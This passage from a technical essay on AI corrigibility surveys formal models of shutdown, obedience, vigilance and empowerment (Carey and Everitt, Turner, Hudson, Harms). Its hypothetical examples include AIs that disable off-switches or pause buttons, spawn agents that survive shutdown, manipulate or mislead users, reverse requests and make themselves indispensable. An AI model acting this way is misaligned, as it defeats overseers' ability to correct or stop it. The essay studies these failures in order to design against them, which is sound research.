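Shah also values definitions based on intent because he hopes they will hold in any environment. An AI that tries to help its users will look for ways to do so on a farm or in a hospital, whereas we may learn little about the hospital by testing outcomes on the farm. Turner replied that his framework helps explain this advantage. People are never sure that they have modelled their situation correctly. If a capable AI is trying to help them, the outcome depends less on the details they got wrong. He admitted that this argument goes beyond the model he had presented.

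Shah agreed with the argument but said he would have understood it before he read about non-obstruction. He seems right about that. The inequality takes a particular game and AI policy as given, and it does not indicate which policies would also do well in other games.

More broadly, he thought Turner's advice to avoid spikes was most useful if the main danger is an AI that maximises the wrong reward function, which he does not consider the best model of the risk. Turner answered that the inequality concerns only the consequences of a policy, regardless of what produced the policy.

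### A model with one request

Michael Dennis went further than Turner and suggested that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. The AI that hides looks like a counterexample, but Carey and Everitt proved a version of the conjecture in which correction is a single request to shut down and people can have very unusual goals.

In their *shutdown problem*, events follow one another in this order:

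$$D_1 \rightarrow H \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow S \rightarrow U$$

- D₁ is what the AI does before the human makes a request.
- H is the request, where 0 means "shut down".
- D₂ is the AI's response to the request.
- S shows whether the AI has really shut down, along with any agents it has created. Again, 0 means that it has.
- U is the human's utility, or how well things turn out for them.

D₂ and S are separate because an AI may decide to obey and still fail to stop. It might have built a second agent at D₁ that keeps running after the AI shuts down. The model can also represent a human who pulls the plug, so that the request shuts the machine down whatever the AI decides.

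An AI with policy π is *obedient* if

$$P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

The "do" means we set the request to "shut down" ourselves and see what follows, instead of waiting for a human to ask. A machine with a broken stop button is therefore disobedient even if its owner would never press it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that a causal definition is natural because if a person can control a system, their instructions presumably affect what it does. A weaker form of obedience covers only the requests people actually make.

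The human is *vigilant* if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid pa^{H}]<\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid pa^{H}]\;\Rightarrow\;H=0$$

Here paᴴ is the information the human has when making the request, and U with the subscript S=0 is the utility they would get if the AI shut down. A vigilant human asks the AI to shut down whenever they can expect to do worse with its actual behaviour than with a shutdown. They may also ask when they don't need to, so someone who always asks is vigilant. An AI *ensures vigilance* if the human is vigilant with probability 1. To do this, it may have to tell them things they would otherwise have missed.

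Finally, an AI is *cautious* if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$$

Zero stands for neutral utility, so people can expect to end up no worse than neutral if they shut down a cautious AI.

Carey and Everitt call an AI with all three properties *shutdown instructable*, and they prove that its expected utility for the human is never below zero. In Carey's summary, the AI has to be obedient and cautious and the overseer has to be vigilant, so the same AI might be safe with one overseer and dangerous with another.

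This version of corrigibility covers most of what Soares and colleagues wanted. An obedient AI helps with its own shutdown, makes sure the request gets through, and stops any agents it has built. It may still manipulate people in ways that do not prevent a necessary shutdown. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no need to stop the AI.

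### Obedience and vigilance are enough

Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction in two steps. A policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$$

An AI passes the test if the human can achieve their goals at least as well with it on as with it switched off, so an AI that shuts down immediately passes. An AI is non-obstructive if it still passes, with its policy unchanged, after every listed change in the human's values and requests.

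A change *preserves vigilance* if the human remains vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. The main theorem is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance.

Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse, and the grower can see the weather before deciding whether to ask it to stop. The third column of the table gives the value if the AI ignores any request to stop.

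| Weather | Chance | Value if the AI carries on | Value if it shuts down | Does she ask it to stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 10 | 4 | No | 10 |
| Cloudy | 20% | 5 | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Frost | 10% | −20 | 2 | Yes | 2 |

The first half of the proof shows that obedience and vigilance prevent obstruction:

1. Take any change in the grower's values and requests that preserves vigilance. She is still vigilant, by assumption.
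2. The AI is still obedient, because obedience depends on what happens after a request and not on who makes it or why.
3. Whenever she asks for a shutdown, she gets one, so she does exactly as well as if the AI had shut down.
4. Whenever she doesn't ask, she can expect to do at least as well as with a shutdown. Otherwise, a vigilant person would have asked.
5. The AI therefore does at least as well as shutdown in every kind of weather, and so also on average.

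In the table, the average is 8 with the AI and 3.8 with a shutdown. Her needless request on cloudy days loses her a point, but she is still no worse off than she would be with a shutdown.

This half nearly restates the definitions. If a human catches every case in which the AI would do worse than shutdown, and always gets the shutdown they ask for, the outcome cannot be worse for them than shutdown. The hard part in practice is finding or creating such a human.

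### Any lapse can obstruct somebody

The other, more surprising half of the theorem is that if an AI ever disobeys the human or leaves them less than vigilant, some change that preserves vigilance will make the AI obstructive.

Suppose the grower sleeps through the frosts because the AI never told her they were dangerous. Her average falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.8. This is still above 3.8, so the AI does not obstruct her present goal. But if she starts growing orchids, a missed frost might be worth −60. Her average would then be 1.8, which is below 3.8, so the AI would obstruct her. The change of goal preserves vigilance in the required sense, because she was already missing the frosts and is as vigilant as before in other weather.

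Now suppose she is fully vigilant, but the AI would ignore a request to stop in clear weather. She never makes such a request, so the fault does no harm. But if she took up recording birdsong, she might want the fans off on clear days and ask the AI to stop. If she valued being ignored on those days at −60, her average would be 0.7 × (−60) + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = −41, while a shutdown would still give her 3.8.

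The general proof works in the same way, by adding a penalty to the human's utility function for cases where the AI goes wrong and making it so large that shutdown would have been better. This works only if there is no limit on how bad a mistake can be. If the grower sleeps through frosts but no goal in S makes a missed frost worse than −40, and the other values stay the same, the AI is non-obstructive for every goal in S.

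Turner's hidden AI can be non-obstructive for the same reason. It is disobedient, because it would not stop if asked, so the theorem guarantees that it obstructs some possible person, perhaps one who hates the idea of a machine that nobody can switch off. But if S contains only painting cars, hoarding pebbles and eating cake, the AI obstructs nobody whose goal is in S. Dennis's conjecture therefore depends on whether S includes goals for which obedience itself matters a great deal.

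Turner's margin also weakens the result. If every goal has payoffs between 0 and 1, a lapse in vigilance that happens one time in a thousand can lower the expected payoff by at most 0.001. An otherwise perfect AI with this flaw would still count as non-obstructive if the margin allowed a loss of 0.001.

In another respect, the theorem covers less than Turner's criterion. Suppose a woman comes to dislike her conversations with an honest, obedient chatbot but keeps talking to it out of habit. Each conversation is now worth −1 to her, and a shutdown would be worth 0. If her new goal is in S, the chatbot obstructs her in Turner's sense, since pol describes what people actually do. The theorem doesn't cover her case because the change in her values has made her less vigilant. An AI can be perfectly obedient and still obstruct people who don't notice that they should stop it. Carey and Everitt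 say they have partly confirmed Dennis's conjecture, which is fair.

### The chatbot that reverses every request

An AI might also work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown aligned* if it always shuts down when the human would otherwise be worse off, whether or not the human asks. Such an AI needs less supervision, and if it is also cautious, its expected utility for the human is never below zero. Every shutdown-instructable AI is shutdown aligned, but a shutdown-aligned AI can be obstructive even when people stay vigilant.

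The proof uses the chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. Half the users like talking to it and value a conversation at +1, while the other half dislike it and value a conversation at −1. Everyone values a shutdown at 0. Users ask for what they want if left alone, but they ask for the opposite after the chatbot manipulates them.

If users make the same requests but care only about being obeyed, we can score +1 when the chatbot does what the user asked and −1 when it doesn't. This reproduces Carey and Everitt's figures of −1 with the chatbot and 0 with a shutdown.

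| User | Request after manipulation | What the chatbot does | Payoff if the conversation matters | Payoff if only obedience matters | Payoff from a shutdown if only obedience matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes talking | Shut down | Carries on | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dislikes talking | Carry on | Shuts down | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |

An honest chatbot that obeys its users would also average +0.5 if the conversation matters to them, but it would score +1 if only obedience matters. The two chatbots are equally good for the actual users. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would happen to people with other values.

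A similar problem arises even if S leaves out unusual goals such as a wish for obedience. Suppose the users are as vigilant as before and still care about the conversation, but have learned to see through the manipulation, so they ask for what they really want. The chatbot keeps doing the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down for those who like talking, who get 0, and continues talking to the others, who get −1. The average is −0.5, which is worse than a shutdown.

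The chatbot avoids this problem with its original users because it can read a reversed request as easily as an honest one. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI with real doubts about the human's values has less freedom. Their result covers a cautious, shutdown-aligned AI that can shut down whenever it decides to but doesn't always do so. If, whenever the human asks it to stop or isn't vigilant, this AI can't rule out that shutting down would be better for them, it has to keep them vigilant and obey the requests they actually make. So uncertainty can make an aligned AI behave somewhat like a corrigible one, but an AI that becomes sure of what people want may stop listening to them.

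### Shutting down is not the same as never switching on

In Turner's "off" world, the AI never did anything. In Carey and Everitt's comparison, the AI shuts down only after D₁, so the shutdown case includes anything it did before then.

Their choice avoids the regress that arises when people would have switched on another AI. The model contains one AI and one request, and it gives shutdown a definite utility, so the formula never refers to a second machine. But somebody has to choose that utility, and if people would start a copy of the AI the next morning, a realistic figure must account for the copy, which raises the same difficulty again.

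The drawback of this choice is that an AI can pass by making itself indispensable, like the one that took over a city's electricity supply. Caution excludes that AI, because shutting it down would leave people at −20, which is below zero.

Caution does this by bringing back a baseline that the AI cannot lower. If the AI is also obedient and ensures vigilance, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\;\ge\;0$$

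Carey and Everitt let us set the zero at whatever level of utility we require. If we set it at the utility people would have had if they never switched the AI on, the two ends of this line give Turner's inequality for the human's present goal. To get his full criterion, we would need caution for every goal in S, with a separate zero for each. We would also have to describe the world without the AI, including any rivals, to set these zeros.

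Caution also depends only on an average, so a cautious AI can still be dangerous to shut down on a particular day. Suppose a shutdown leaves people 1 point above zero on nineteen days out of twenty and 15 points below zero on the other. The expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2, so the AI is cautious. But on that one day it is as indispensable as the AI that runs the city's power. A stricter version of caution would require a shutdown to be harmless in every possible situation.

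### Caution needs the values we don't know

Suppose an AI controls a theatre's lights. If we care only about the electricity bill, we lose nothing by shutting the AI down at any time. If we care about the audience, a shutdown during a play may ruin the evening, and it may seriously injure an actor who is on a ladder. We cannot tell whether the AI is cautious until we know which of these things matter and how much.

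The definition of vigilance contains the human's utility function too. This is a serious difficulty for the algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose, which chooses the policy with the highest task reward among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. The algorithm finds such a policy if one exists, but designers need the human's true utility function to apply it directly. If they had that, they could build an AI that maximised it, and requests would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that people want corrigible AI because designers might get the utility function wrong. They add that being able to instruct the AI could still help to prevent obstruction, presumably because the people using it might later have other goals.

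Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate caution and vigilance. Attainable Utility Preservation may bring an AI closer to caution by favouring small or reversible effects, though it directly protects the agent's own abilities, not people's. To make people more vigilant, designers could have AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, train an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or use tools that detect lying from an AI's internal workings. Any of these might help, but the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

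Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it may be dangerous if the machine runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt think an AI that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user. An orderly handover would also help with caution, since it does less damage than a sudden stop.

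### Older methods in the same model

Carey and Everitt also used their model to check three earlier methods for making an AI accept shutdown.

*Utility indifference* gives the agent a reward for being shut down, chosen so that the agent has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request. But at D₁ the agent plans as if nobody will ask it to stop, so it may create other agents that won't stop when it does.

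*Causal indifference* corrects this. The agent prepares to be told either to stop or to carry on, but ignores its own influence over which request it receives. So it has a reason to avoid creating agents that cannot be stopped, but it still has no reason to keep the human well informed.

Suppose an agent with either design gets a small reward for misleading its users. Half of the users want it to carry on, which is worth +1 to them. Carrying on is worth −4 to the others, but half of those forget to ask it to stop after it misleads them. The agent obeys every request it receives, yet the average value to users is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, compared with 0 for a shutdown. The agent misleads users only to get the unrelated reward, and their forgetting is a side effect.

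*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* makes the agent learn what the human values and maximise that. The agent shuts down when it should if it can infer those values exactly and some further conditions hold. But if it misunderstands how people make mistakes, it may ignore a good instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the agent manipulates a person's answer and then tries to undo the distortion. Because its model of the person is wrong, it adjusts incorrectly, and the person would have been better off if it had shut down.

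### Counting the ways to change an AI

A request to shut down is only one kind of correction, since people may also want an AI to carry on in a different way. In the summer of 2020 Turner devised a measure of how many different ways they can change it, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})}\;\mathcal{I}\big(\pi^{H}_{t};\,\pi^{AI}_{n}\,\big|\,s_t,\pi^{AI}_{t}\big)$$

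π^H is the human's policy at time t, and π^AI is the AI's policy, which may have changed by the later time n. The current state is s. The symbol 𝓘 stands for mutual information, here between the human's policy and the AI's later one. We calculate it for the mixture of possible human policies that makes it largest. Π^human contains only policies that people are able to think of and follow, so cleverer people may find the same AI more corrigible.

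For example, suppose someone can sit down at a terminal and install any one of four new policies. The AI's later policy shows which one they chose, so the measure is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI blocks half of all attempts at random, keeping its old policy each time, the measure falls to 1 bit. If it disables the terminal, the measure is 0. An AI that people can only leave running or switch off scores at most 1 bit, even if it always obeys promptly.

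Only a change in the AI's policy counts toward the measure. A robot with a fixed rule to copy its owner jumps left whenever she does, but her jump doesn't count because it leaves the rule unchanged.

Turner uses a similar idea to separate persuasion from manipulation. An AI that gives people true and unbiased information leaves them free to ignore its advice, so they can still install different policies if they want different things. If an AI manipulates everyone into installing the same policy, the measure is 0 because their choices no longer make a difference.

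An AI can score perfectly on this measure without giving people what they ask for. One that always installs the opposite of the policy they choose can do so, because we can still work out what they wanted. So can an AI that kills its owner just before adopting the policy she requested. Turner mentions both cases, and adds that the measure ignores what people lose by making a correction and that they could raise the score by making many trivial changes. He considers the score hard to measure and unsafe for a clever AI to maximise.

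Obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense excludes the AI that installs the opposite, at least when the request is to shut down. Non-obstruction excludes the one that kills its owner, as long as S contains goals she has to be alive to achieve. Turner's measure also lets us compare an AI that people can adjust in thousands of ways with one they can only stop. The hidden AI would score 0 on this measure but be non-obstructive for most goals, so this measure, too, differs from non-obstruction.

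### Scoring actions as if the AI refused every update

An AI may be easy to change in principle and still have a reason to prevent the change. Hudson addresses this reason by defining a goal as corrigible if the possibility of a proper update never affects which actions are best for that goal. A proper update is a change of goal, or a shutdown, made through a channel the developers have approved.

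His method turns an ordinary goal G into a corrigible one. It starts by giving the agent a free choice between accepting and rejecting updates whenever it acts. An agent that can reject an update at no cost has no reason to pay for a more elaborate way of avoiding it, such as cutting the wire to its off-switch. The new goal then rewards each action by how well it would serve G *if the agent rejected updates*, and adds a small bonus for accepting them:

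$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}(i=1)$$

Here a is an action such as fetching coffee, and i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them. Q_G is the total future reward the agent could expect under the original goal. The bonus is δ, and the last symbol has the same value as i. The agent maximizes only the reward for its present step, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. It can still take the future into account, because Q_G includes later rewards.

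Suppose a task is worth 10 points, there is an even chance that people will ask the agent to stop, and disabling the off-switch subtracts 1 point. The scores with a bonus of 0.1 are as follows.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
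| Disable the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best under the original goal by refusing to stop, but under the new goal by doing the task and accepting any request to stop. Unlike the reward for shutting down that Soares and colleagues considered, the new goal gives the agent no reason to provoke a request, since its score doesn't depend on whether one arrives.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible if G is *basic*, meaning it doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake. He also proves that the agent performs as well as before until the first update signal. For the second result, he assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal, except that the chance of a goal change may differ. People might treat corrigible agents differently, but he expects this to be an advantage because people would be more willing to cooperate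 with them.

Developers also have to ensure that the agent scores lower if it interferes with the update channel. If the agent in the table could disable its switch without lowering its score, both ways of accepting updates would score 10.1, and it would have no reason to leave the switch alone. Letting the agent refuse updates without a penalty is also risky, because if training fails and the agent keeps its original goal, it will prefer to refuse.

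The original version of the paper, from October 2025, reports two experiments in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares), where agents learned the new goals effectively and behaved as intended. A later summary by Hudson also describes tests on language models that write code. The systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and they still performed well when nobody updated them. These results are encouraging because the theorem is useful only if the agent learns the transformed goal. They are weaker evidence about an AI that knows a great deal about its developers and could find ways to interfere while giving up almost nothing.

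Hudson's transformation addresses only obedience among Carey and Everitt's three requirements, and leaves vigilance and caution to whoever chooses the original goal. Suppose that goal is to make paperclips. The transformed AI will accept a new goal when somebody sends one, but until then it makes paperclips as efficiently as before. If it can strip a town of metal before anyone sends a new goal, it obstructs nearly everyone who lives there but is still corrigible by Hudson's definition.

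## Is it better to increase people's power than to forbid losses?

If an AI knows that a village's well is contaminated but doesn't tell anyone, it is still non-obstructive, because the villagers are as healthy as they would have been without it. Turner's criterion rules out losses but gives an AI no reason to help. Other researchers have tried rewarding an AI for increasing what people can do, which would give it a reason to warn the villagers. Whether this is also safe depends on which situation is used as the baseline for the reward, which goals are included and how competent people are assumed to be.

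### Counting the futures a person can choose

The oldest reward of this kind is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions influence the states that come after them. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the job of raising a person's empowerment, which they write as

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p}\;\mathcal{I}\big(A_1,\ldots,A_T;\;S_T\mid s\big)$$

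Here, s is the current state, A₁ to A_T are the person's next T actions, and S_T is the resulting state. The symbol 𝓘 is mutual information, and p gives the probability of each possible sequence of actions, chosen to make the mutual information as large as possible. If each sequence determines the resulting state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in T actions.

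Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person to use, and door D leads to the same place as door C. With every door shut, the person can only stay put, which is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B and C lets the person reach two more places, for three in total, or about 1.6 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing. The robot can therefore open the two useful doors without guessing where the person wants to go.

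The figure is lower when the results of a person's actions are partly random. A lift that always goes to whichever of two floors its passenger chooses gives her 1 bit. If it stops at the wrong floor one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, and if it stops at a random floor, she has none.

Turner's power averages attainable utility across goals, but empowerment doesn't depend on goals. It counts distinguishable states, so access to a room full of smoke raises it as much as access to a library. It also scores each state by itself, without comparing it to a world where the AI is off. And since p is the best possible mixture of actions, regardless of what the person would actually do, a passenger who sits down in a cockpit has the same empowerment as the pilot.

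### Blocks, landers and kitchens

Du and colleagues first tried the idea on a simulated person in a grid, with a heavy block on each of the person's four sides. Their assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Across 100 random goals, they compared it with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, successful trials only |
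|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither moved again. Increasing the person's empowerment avoided this deadlock but took more steps.

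They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Computing empowerment was too slow for a live game, so the copilot simulated ten random continuations and received a bonus for how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that had no bonus. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They reported a greater sense of control with it too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

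The bonus had to be small, because a large one made the copilot override the player and hover. Landing removes the options that empowerment measures. For a player whose goal is to land, a copilot that only hovers is worse than no copilot, so it fails Turner's test if S includes landing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trains an assistant to raise a person's *effective empowerment*, the information that the person's action gives about a later state. This is calculated from how the person usually behaves, rather than from how an imagined person would act. Oddly, people with settled habits can then score zero. An action can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about it, so a commuter who always turns left at a junction has no effective empowerment there, however good the roads are.

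Myers and colleagues also prove a link with reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

J is the reward people can expect, averaged over the goals they might have, and β measures how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. Raising effective empowerment raises a lower bound on J. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach any state of the world, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Few people's goals are spread that way. Because J is an average, the result also allows one goal to become impossible while others get easier.

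Their method did well in simulation, but nobody tested it with real people. In three kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the assistant and an imitation of a human player scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. An assistant that inferred the player's reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The older method of Du and colleagues did worse than the random assistant in all three kitchens.

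Myers and colleagues see the main danger as a conflict between a person's options and their goal. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their options would have a reason to discourage them from having one. The hovering copilot has the same fault. People often want options in order to use them, and most ways of using an option close off others. Non-obstruction tests whether the AI makes a couple who want a child less able to have one, and doesn't count the options they give up as a loss.

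### When the help goes to somebody else

Overcooked has one person to assist, whereas Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, also included a bystander. In their five-by-five grid worlds, a user and a bystander each walk to goals that keep reappearing, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. They trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to serve the goal the user seemed to have. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under each assistant with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost effective empowerment relative to that baseline.

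| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants were not trained to hurt anyone. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Assistants that served an inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because a moving bystander interfered with the user's route. The other assistants had less reason to do this because their estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

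These percentages compare the trained assistant with a random assistant rather than with no assistant, so they are not rates of obstruction in Turner's sense. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box that the trained assistant never moves. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by luck, so the bystander counts as disempowered. With no assistant, the box would have stayed where it was, so the bystander loses nothing by Turner's test. The comparison can also miss losses, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. A trained assistant can then look harmless beside it while still leaving the bystander worse off than with no assistant.

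One obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant whose reward depended only on the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two people equally, and they say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. A sum also allows the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment whenever the user's rises by more.

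### Many goals, many people

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to limit such trades in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They bring goals back in. A goal g is an event that a person might want to happen, and V_h(g) is the probability that person h brings it about by trying. With the settings they used in their experiment, the person's power is log₂ X_h, and the AI's reward at each moment is U:

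$$X_h=\sum_{g}V_h(g)^2,\qquad U=-\Big(\sum_{h}\frac{1}{X_h}\Big)^{1.1}$$

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The reciprocal protects people who have few options. If two people each have X = 2, the fractions add up to 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises that person's fraction from 1/2 to 1, and no gift to the other can make up for this, because the other fraction is always above zero. The protection weakens as people have more options. If both have ten certain options, the AI may take one from the first person as long as it gives the second person two more. Heitzig and Potham list "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the expected behaviours of their AI, but the definition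 concerns the combined score, so a particular person can still lose power.

A particular goal can also become harder to achieve while X rises. If someone has a 60% chance of achieving either of two goals, they contribute 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 to X. An AI that makes the first goal impossible and raises the chance of the second to 90% increases that contribution to 0.9² = 0.81. The AI has made the person more powerful by this measure, but it has obstructed them by Turner's criterion.

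The model of human competence is the best part of the proposal. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly out of habit and sometimes choose badly, so more options mean more mistakes. A parameter β measures how good people's choices are. If each option fulfils a different goal, the AI does best to offer about e^β − 1 options, which is 19 when β is 3 and about 2 when β is 1. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. The same assumption gives the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In one small model where the person errs 10% of the time, the AI checks twice before it obeys.

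In all five training runs of their experiment, a robot in a gridworld learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the formula can produce helpful behaviour in a tiny world with one person. In other situations they analysed, the AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed AI can't assist anyone, and it might disable the pause button too if it considered itself helpful enough. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make them cooperate less well. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they raise total human power, but disabling the pause button is still a failure of corrigibility.

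### Power as the difference our values make

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attempted to put correction at the centre. His agenda, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), proposes an AI whose only goal is to empower a designated person, the *principal*, to guide and correct it. Among the training methods that Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, suggest is to reward a system according to a formal measure of corrigibility, and they point to one that Harms published in 2024. At its core is this definition of power:

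$$\mathrm{power}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[v(d)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[v(d')\big]$$

The terms are as follows.

- x is the environment, which includes whatever the AI does.
- v and v′ are two sets of values that the principal might have. We draw both at random from a fixed distribution Q, which gives simple values more weight.
- d is the outcome when the principal acts as someone with values v would act, but really has values v′.
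- d′ is the outcome when the principal has values v′ and acts on them.

The difference is how much better the outcome is, judged by v, when the principal acts on v instead of some other values.

The mismatch in d ensures that good outcomes count as power only when a person's actions affect them. Harms imagines Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. The expected value of her dinner is 44.5. If her order had come from random values, the expected value would have been the average for the three foods, about 13.3, so her power is the difference, about 31. Servants who always bring what she orders raise it to nearly 57. If the servants instead ignore her orders, read her face and always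 bring what she really wants, she eats pizza every night, but her power is zero because her actions make no difference. An AI that learned our wishes perfectly and stopped listening to us would also leave us with zero power.

Harms's measure is based on how people would really act on each set of values, so it allows for their mistakes, as Turner's pol does. It also includes values people don't have. Harms fixed Q, the distribution of values, in advance because an AI could otherwise raise the score by changing which values people were likely to have, for instance by making their values more random.

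### The penalty for changing people's minds

A fixed Q doesn't stop an AI from brainwashing the principal if that happens to increase power. Harms therefore multiplies two quantities:

$$\mathrm{corrigibility}(\pi)=\mathrm{empowerment}(\pi)\times\mathrm{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the *null policy*, under which the AI does nothing. Empowerment here means the principal's expected power under π minus their expected power under π₀. The second factor compares the values the principal is likely to end up with in the two cases. It is 1 if they are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge.

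Harms immediately saw that this was too crude. Someone who asks an AI about the history of philosophy may come away with different values and be glad of it. Suppose she would be equally likely to hold either of two views without the AI, but has an 80% chance of holding the second after talking with it. Under one similarity function that Harms mentions, the factor is about 0.82, which lowers the AI's score from 10 to 8.2, so the AI would score higher by changing the subject.

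A commenter pointed out that the penalty also discourages an AI from protecting people. If a propagandist would have changed the principal's values while the AI did nothing, an AI that stops him is penalized for making those values differ from the null case. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, since the AI might have to change the values itself, as the propagandist would have. A further problem, related to the "hall of mirrors", arises over long periods. People whose AI did nothing would probably replace it, and the replacement might change their values. The first AI would then have a reason to make the same changes as its imaginary successor.

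As a remedy, he suggested comparing the AI with one that does nothing for only a moment. This resolves the cases of the propagandist and the successor, but it brings back the weakness of stepwise baselines, because if an AI nudges someone's values slightly every day, each comparison starts from the values it has already nudged.

### How the measure rewards ruin

Harms withdrew the measure a year after publishing it. While working through a toy problem, he had found that an AI could score well by making the world terrible.

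For example, a principal might be equally likely to be a gardener or a musician. A world of gardens is worth 10 to a gardener and 0 to a musician, and a world of music is worth the reverse. Either world is worth −100 to someone whose pursuit the AI has wrecked. The example assumes, as Harms does, that people's actions reveal their values exactly, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome and knows the principal's real values.

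An AI that simply obeys scores 10 − 5 = 5. In the first term, the principal acts on v, and the outcome is worth 10 by v. In the second, the principal acts on v′, which is the same as v half the time. The outcome is worth 10 when they match and 0 when they differ, so the term is 5.

If the AI obeys but also wrecks the pursuit that its principal didn't ask for, gardeners get their gardens but the world has no music. The first term is still 10. In the second term, the outcome is now worth −100 whenever v and v′ differ, so the term falls to −45 and the score rises to 55. The AI has gained 50 points by ruining the outcome for values that its principal doesn't hold.

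It can also harm the principal. A third AI checks whether the principal's actions match their real values. It obeys when the two differ and wrecks everything when they match.

| AI | First term | Second term | Score | What a real gardener or musician gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Obeys and wrecks the other pursuit | 10 | −45 | 55 | 10 |
| Wrecks everything if actions match values | −45 | −100 | 55 | −100 |

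In reality people's actions nearly always match their values, so the third AI would nearly always wreck everything. It incurs no penalty for the damage, because when v and v′ are the same, the two terms are equal and cancel. It has to obey only when v and v′ differ.

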